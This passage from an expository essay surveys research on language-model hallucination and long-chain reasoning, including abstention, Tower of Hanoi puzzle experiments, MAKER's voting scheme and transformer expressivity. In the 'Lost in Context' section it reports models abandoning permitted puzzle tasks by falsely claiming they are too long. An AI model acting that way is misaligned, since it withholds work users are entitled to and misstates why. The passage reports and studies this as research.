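Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The second term subtracts about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. The same theorem includes a method with an error rate of about 20.1%, so the bound could not be much higher. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls below 8%. The popular claim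 that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations holds only approximately, and only for very large datasets.

The bound is useless for capital cities, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain the invented journal article that ChatGPT gave the physician, because publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists. In a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store publication titles and that a database would be more reliable.

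### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after the prediction stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucination on the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 1% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

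On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but almost anyone who needed to rely on the answers would prefer GPT-5-mini.

A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability c of being right expects c − (1 − c)L from answering. This is positive when

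c > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. On SimpleQA, with a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored higher by answering none of the questions.

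Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how sure it must be before answering. They admit that ordinary use differs, since people seldom tell a chatbot how sure to be. A model could learn to withhold uncertain answers when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### Error rates in 2026

In February 2026 they tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

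| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with self-check | Wrong with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The self-check cut Gemini's errors by two thirds with no logic engine or outside source. It also lowered accuracy by ten points, which would deter a developer competing on accuracy. The models also judged their own knowledge badly. When the question included a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the self-check.

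In a more recent test, from April 2026, GPT-5.5 reached a record 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge benchmark but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, according to the technology site Live in the Future. Since the model got 57% of all questions right, the hallucination rate is probably a share of the remaining questions, which would put wrong answers at a little under 39% of the total. Both benchmarks test facts that are hard to recall (one SimpleQA question asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico), so neither figure is an error rate for everyday use. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the figures show that a model can set an accuracy record and still often give false answers instead of declining to answer.

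### The argument that no model can always be right

A separate argument from the theory of computation leads to a more sweeping conclusion. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and a computer program could in principle produce them all. In their terms, a model hallucinates if, however long its training, it still gets at least one question wrong. They then construct a set of correct answers that defeats any given list of models. A small version looks like this:

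| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. The list can be any length, and each stage of a model's training can have its own row. If any string of text can be an answer, there are infinitely many possible answers, so the correct answer to question *n* can differ from the answers of models 1 through *n*. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the idea with an impossible request, that a model generate a grammatical sentence it cannot generate.

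The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the title suggests. Its correct answers are chosen specifically to contradict the models, so it does not imply that a model must get questions about drug doses or contract law wrong. For any list of models, there is some set of correct answers that every model on the list fails to match. No single set does this for all possible models, because a program that computes those answers would never be wrong about them.

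Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. The construction forces the 41st model to be wrong only from question 41 onwards, and those questions together make up less than one query in a trillion. The model may make other errors, but the proof doesn't require any. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, points out that the inevitability results describe the worst case. A related 2025 paper's reply to those results is its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

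The main problem with using this argument in the dispute over explicit reasoning is that it also applies to systems that reason explicitly. Cyc is a computer program, so it can have a row in the table, and so can a solver or a language model with a solver attached. The argument would even apply to human experts, as long as each of them always answered. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models need external aids, such as knowledge bases or human control, before anyone uses them automatically for safety-critical decisions. They are right that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside knowledge, because it has information about the correct answers beyond its training examples. But the help comes from that extra information, regardless of whether the system reasons by explicit rules. Once the combined system is complete, somebody could construct a new bottom row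 for it.

Some problems need more steps than a model can carry out before it answers. For example, listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, and a larger network of the same design doesn't change that. Symbolic programs face the same limits, although a solver that runs out of time can report that it has no answer.

A language model can also avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that answers nothing does not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can, for example, add 3 and 8 or give the chemical symbol for gold. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The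 open problem is to build a system that can answer far more questions and still abstain from those it cannot answer correctly.

### Training a model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compares two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose between answering and saying "I don't know", with a penalty for errors. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to estimate how likely each proposed answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded a required confidence. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 new questions at required confidences of 65% and 85%.

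The selector was compared with a filter that needed less computation and used the original model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often it was right. The selector answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Reinforcement learning gave no clear result, because the differences between the four versions, each tried three times, were within the range of chance. One obstacle is that when the model answers on every practice attempt, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so it does not directly train the model to abstain.

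The selector did not generalize well to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those wrong, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher. The grading was harsh because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A check of 150 responses found 40 that the program had marked wrong but whose meaning was correct. Correcting these grades left the trivia result almost unchanged and still did not show that the selector did better than always abstaining on NQ-Open.

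Models may have better information about their limits than their answers suggest. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five families on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each model produced its first token, the study compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. The higher-scoring option matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Answering usually scored lower relative to abstaining when the question was unanswerable, so the model had detected some sign of the problem, but answering still scored higher on 27% of those questions.

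The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that produced the margin by learning which parts they could switch off without harming the decision. A median of 5.2% of the parts mattered. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the parts that favoured answering tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but even amplifying those that favoured abstaining a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

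A small network that read the activity of these parts chose correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone. It reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The average gain on two unfamiliar datasets was 6.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so the method may not catch errors such as a mistaken birthday. Their results suggest that some hallucinations occur because the model fails to act on information it already contains, and that more learning could repair this failure.

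### What a knowledge base changes

No system, including an explicit reasoner, can answer every possible question without error. None of the theorems rules out a learned model that answers the questions it can get right and declines the rest. The experiments show that such a model is hard to build, and that an abstention method that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

A logic engine would not help much with the facts that cause the most trouble, such as a stranger's birthday, because no rule can derive them. The system must either look the date up in a record or abstain. Search tools supply such records and reduce hallucination, but a model trained to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing.

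A knowledge base has an advantage here because a program can determine with certainty whether it contains an entry, while a language model can only estimate whether it knows something. But the entries may be false. If one in a thousand of Cyc's 25 million assertions were wrong, its inference engine would reason from 25,000 false assertions in the same way as from the true ones. A language model that turns the user's question into a query may also look up the wrong person.

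Missing facts can also cause errors, depending on how the program treats them. A database can report that it has no entry for Tweety, but s(CASP) treats what it can't prove as false. If Tweety is a penguin and nobody has recorded it, the program will conclude that Tweety flies and give a valid explanation. To prevent this, the designer has to distinguish "false" from "not recorded", which means the program will answer fewer questions.

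## How errors build up over long chains of steps

A model that has every fact it needs can still fail at a long task by making one mistake. As with Cyc's long arguments, if the model gets each of n steps right with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task of 1,023 steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. Better models can complete longer tasks, but their chance of success still falls as the number of steps grows, reaching one half after about 690 steps at 99.9% accuracy and about 6,900 steps at 99.99%.

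The number 1,023 comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle at the centre of a long argument about whether language models can reason. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks have to move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then they have to move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

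Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves required, so even a constant error rate per move can make the success rate appear to collapse suddenly. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of success is 88% with seven disks, 60% with nine, 13% with eleven and under 2% with twelve.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models. The researchers, who were at Apple, wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust, and they suspected that models had already seen the standard mathematics tests in training. Their other puzzles were:

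- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

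The experiments mainly compared models with and without long chains of thought. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same base. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. An attempt failed if it included any illegal move, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

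On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

Some of the results seem hard to explain by a build-up of slips alone. Chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The prompt contained a short recursive procedure that a model only had to carry out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened in Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence because the procedure told the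 model to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends, which could take far more steps than the solution itself.

The positions of the errors are also evidence against a constant error rate. In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. One error per 100 moves is 99% accuracy, and a model that accurate on every move would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and usually went wrong by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize, but acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow range of reasoning.

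### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiment had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves of a twelve-disk puzzle but not a thirteen-disk one, and the experiment had included puzzles over that limit. Some models had also cut their answers short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat with three seats can't get six or more pairs across, yet models had scored zero for not solving them.

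Lawsen then asked four models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and each answer took under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a firm result. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model can reproduce one from memory. More importantly for the dispute over explicit components, the program has to be run by an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), which follows explicit rules that were not learned through training. The test is therefore good evidence for combining a model with an interpreter, but weak evidence about what the model can carry out alone.

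The comment's origin hurt its reception. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing, and a note says Claude would have been first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. An early version stated five tokens per move while its formulas used ten. It also assumed that models write out all their moves again at every step, which they don't. Readers blamed the mistakes on hallucination, although Lawsen attributes the second one to a human reviewer. None of this affects the point about the boat, which anyone can check. The point about output limits is weaker, since by Lawsen's own estimate the limits allow twelve disks, and most models collapsed before nine.

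Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting. They asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous answer had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This rules out answer length as the whole explanation, but not compounding errors, because a mistake at any stage still ruined the attempt. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

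The critics were right about River Crossing. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the impossible puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they are very repetitive because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat, which has few solutions. A long task made of simple steps can therefore be easier than a short one that requires search.

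In a later version of their paper, the Apple researchers dropped the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks, but stood by their conclusion. They pointed out that errors came long before the models reached any limit, about a tenth of the way through a ten-disk solution. They also tested whether chance caused the errors. A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so over thousands of tokens it will sometimes draw a bad one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token. With random draws, DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks, but at temperature zero it already failed at eight.

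So random token sampling doesn't explain the collapse. But the test is small, because there is only one standard puzzle for each number of disks. A model that always picks the most likely token gives nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. The test also doesn't rule out that small errors build up inside the network, which could make the wrong token the most likely one.

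Later work partly supports Lawsen on the shrinking chains of thought. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to twelve disks, all within the models' token limits. A panel of language models sorted the failures into wrong solutions and cases where the model gave up, claiming the task was too long.

| Model | Share of failures from giving up |
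|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Apple studied the two models at the top most closely. A model that gives up might have failed anyway, so these figures don't show that it could have solved the puzzle. But further training on successful solutions without such claims more than halved how often models gave up, which suggests that much of the giving up is habit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost nine in ten failures were real errors.

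### A model of accumulating error

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an attention-based explanation for those real errors. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a long repetitive task, each step depends on only a few of those tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to the rest.

Imagine a perfect network for the task, and compare its internal result with that of the real one. The difference has q components, one for each direction in which a wrong token could plausibly win. Each component follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its spread grows in proportion to the length of the task, c, because the same slight misweighting recurs at every token and the effects add up. The network outputs a wrong token once the total difference crosses a threshold. The probability that it never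 does so is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where a is the accuracy on the whole task, r is a noise rate, and γ and Γ are standard functions, the incomplete and complete gamma functions. For q = 2, this reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this formula, using an illustrative r of 0.0001, to independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating error |
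|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulating errors barely affect accuracy on short tasks, but accuracy falls steeply as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its scores were near perfect with five disks and collapsed at about eight disks and above.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to list the first c moves for ten disks. The disks' labels were shuffled so that the model couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt gave a rule for finding which disk to move: write the move number in binary and count places from the right until the first 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk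 moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the formula. The simpler formula for independent errors did not fit the data well.

On ordinary addition, the new formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow a single method, the formula fitted. They also tried to reduce the noise directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labeled with its place. Flash then beat the stronger Pro model, which was given a plain prompt. This result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the fitted curves, since many processes could produce a curve of that shape.

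They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues would count carrying out steps correctly as part of reasoning, so some of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. The distinction still matters in practice, because small errors can be reduced or corrected, while a model that could not work out how to solve the puzzle would need a different remedy.

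### Tests on newer models

Newer models still collapse on larger puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of them the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But the Tower of Hanoi can't distinguish the two, since the pⁿ formula, as they note themselves, also produces a sharp collapse as disks are added.

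*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) addresses the objection about output limits by leaving out any puzzle whose solution wouldn't fit. A model that can write 32,000 tokens, for example, gets puzzles with at most eight disks. Across all 44 tasks in the benchmark, GPT-5's accuracy was 16.81% lower without tools than with them, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano's was 43.95% lower. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since these tests, so the results are a poor guide to where today's best models collapse.

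### A million moves without an error

An unreliable process can produce a reliable result if something corrects its errors often enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model therefore has no long history to interfere with its answer, and its error rate per move did not rise with the number of disks. MAKER repeats each call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

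To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k votes of its own. Any particular sequence of that kind has the probability

pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ.

Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability becomes

pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ.

The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence for the right answer pairs off with one for the wrong answer in this way, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win overall. One of them must eventually win, so the probability that the right one does is

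pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p = 0.99, a chain of a million steps has practically no chance of success without voting. With a lead of three votes, the probability of choosing wrongly at any one step is about one in 970,000, and all million steps succeed about 36% of the time. A lead of four cuts the error probability by another factor of 99, to about one in 96 million, and raises the chance of success to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

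Voting works this well only when each call handles a small piece of the task. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so there would hardly ever be a correct answer to vote for.

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate per move was on the order of one in 1,000, and Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same reasoning.

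The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full task, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and discarding suspicious answers made this less common. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

MAKER also needs someone to divide the task into steps in advance. Each step must be easy enough that the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, and two responses count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly. People also supplied the strategy, so the result shows only that a model can carry out a plan it is given.

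### Steps that voting cannot fix

If the model is more likely to be wrong than right at some step, voting makes an error more likely. With p = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and under 2% when a ten-vote lead is required. MAKER never revisits earlier steps, so one such step can ruin the whole task.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checker Jumping. They gave models the optimal strategy and had them make one move per call, with a required lead of three votes. Unlike MAKER, they did not discard suspicious answers. Most steps had almost no errors, but with twelve or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few. It mostly chose the right move but left out a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2, a newer model, tended to add one. The disks in the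 Tower of Hanoi are numbered, which makes such mistakes less likely and may explain why voting worked so well there.

Difficulty did not rise steadily with the size of the puzzle. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers per side, 100% with 14, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16. Success depended on whether the model met a step that it consistently got wrong. Different models failed at different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these failures, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

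Their remedy, a system called LEAD, has the model look ahead. When repeated answers for the next move disagree, LEAD prompts the model for the next eight moves at once, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counts votes from these longer answers. When the model gets a step wrong in isolation, it often gets it right as part of a longer sequence. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers per side and 80% of those with 17. A puzzle with 17 checkers per side takes 323 moves, and each attempt used about 43 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as simple voting. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, so it may have been capable of more.

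### Whose victory is MAKER?

Both sides can cite MAKER as evidence. A learned model chose each of the million moves without a logic engine, but it could not have completed the task alone. People wrote the strategy, divided up the task and programmed the rules for counting votes and discarding answers. Those rules can be inspected, were not produced by training, and can reject an answer while the system is running, so MAKER goes beyond learning in the sense defined earlier.

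Unlike a verifier, MAKER's explicit part contains nothing about the puzzle. MAKER would accept an illegal move that led by three votes, whereas a simulator like Apple's would always reject it. Confidence in MAKER's answer comes from a measured error rate and the assumption that errors are independent, so the result is a record of success rather than a proof. It is still strong evidence that long tasks need neither a logic engine nor a model that almost never makes mistakes.

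It is much less certain how far this extends beyond puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, a program of a dozen lines can list all the moves with very little computation. MAKER would be more useful on tasks for which nobody can write such a program, but those tasks are also the hardest to divide into small steps with answers that match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let the model divide up the work itself, but their preliminary tests were on multiplying long numbers, which a calculator can also do.

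## What learned models can reason out on their own

MAKER's designers gave the model its strategy, so its million correct moves don't show whether a model can find a plan for itself. The strongest objection to explicit reasoning components is that current models can find plans, and do much more, without help. If so, the claim that learned models cannot reason is false, and the case for a logic engine has to depend on reliability, checking or aims.

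### Combining known parts

The classical argument against neural networks is that they don't combine known parts systematically. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observe that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist who has memorised a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but native speakers never know just one. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that speakers build both sentences from the same words by the same rules. They conclude that thoughts also have parts and a grammar, because thoughts follow the same pattern.

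They saw no reason to expect a network to make the same inference for every sentence of the same form. A classical program derives "A" from "A and B" because of the sentence's form, whatever A and B are. A network makes that inference only if training has strengthened the right connections, which depends on how often the patterns occurred together. It could therefore learn the inference for some sentences but not others.

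In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus showed what happens when a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tends to answer 1110. The part of the network that produces the last digit has only ever had to produce 0, and what the other parts learned about copying doesn't carry over to it. A person would more likely learn one rule, "repeat the input", that covers every digit.

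In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) showed that a standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can learn to combine parts if its training requires it. Each training episode used a new artificial language with a randomly generated grammar. The network saw a few instructions with their correct outputs, then had to carry out new instructions that combined the same words differently. Memorising the answers didn't help, because the words had different meanings in the next episode.

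Lake and Baroni then gave the same test to the network and to 25 people. After studying 14 examples, the people answered 80.7% of the new instructions exactly right. The best of ten trained networks scored 82.4% when it drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, and 100% when it always gave its most likely answer. The 82.4% is close to the human score partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate, so the 100% is more informative. Their method also brought the error rate below 1% on an established benchmark that introduces the word "jump" alone and then tests instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

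This result refutes the claim that networks cannot be systematic. But the method required a special curriculum, and the benchmark tests covered new words and combinations rather than new sentence structures. Fodor and Pylyshyn's narrower point, that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematic behaviour, still stands.

### Symbols inside the network

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network that did behave systematically might simply be implementing a classical symbol system. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the resulting dilemma. A network theory of the mind either fails to explain systematic thought, or explains it by implementing a "language of thought" and so offers no alternative to one. This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to do without symbols, but an engineer can accept the second outcome, because a network that had learned to run a symbol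 system would reason systematically without an added logic engine.

Some networks do seem to have learned mechanisms of this kind. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave language models sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB, then had them complete a new sequence with unfamiliar tokens. Parts of the early layers turned each token into a marker of its role in the pattern, parts of the middle layers predicted which role came next, and parts of the later layers looked up the token that filled that role. This is close to the use of variables that Marcus's copying network lacked.

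*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a two-step inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

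Both findings make it hard to argue that a network can only match surface patterns. But they concern very short inferences, and neither shows that a model contains a general logic engine. Such mechanisms also wouldn't count as explicit components, because training produced them.

### Why writing out steps adds computing power

Longer inferences run into a limit that doesn't depend on training. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, regardless of the problem's size, and processes all the tokens in parallel within each layer.

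Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times, and a model must immediately say where the ball is. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, but the model has only, say, 100 layers to combine them. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. This class includes multiplication and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains. Most complexity theorists think that tracking the cups is outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this.

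A chain of thought removes the difficulty because the model writes down the ball's position after every swap. Each new step then needs only the last position and the next swap. The text serves as memory, and computation grows with its length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a given length adds. For an input of n tokens and t(n) written steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that

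TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

TIME is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in the given number of steps. CoT is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. The left half therefore means that a transformer can match any computation of t(n) steps by writing t(n) tokens. The right half limits what the transformer can do, since an ordinary computer could reproduce all of it in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

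In the proof of the left half, the transformer imitates the machine, which moves a reading head along a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to locate it, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote.

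The table combines these results with more recent ones from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Cup tracking and any other task that needs a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes a computer much more than n² steps |
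| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a few lines of working add almost nothing, but a thousand can add a lot. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists several problems, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, for which the chain of reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input. This result is for transformers with a simplified form of attention.

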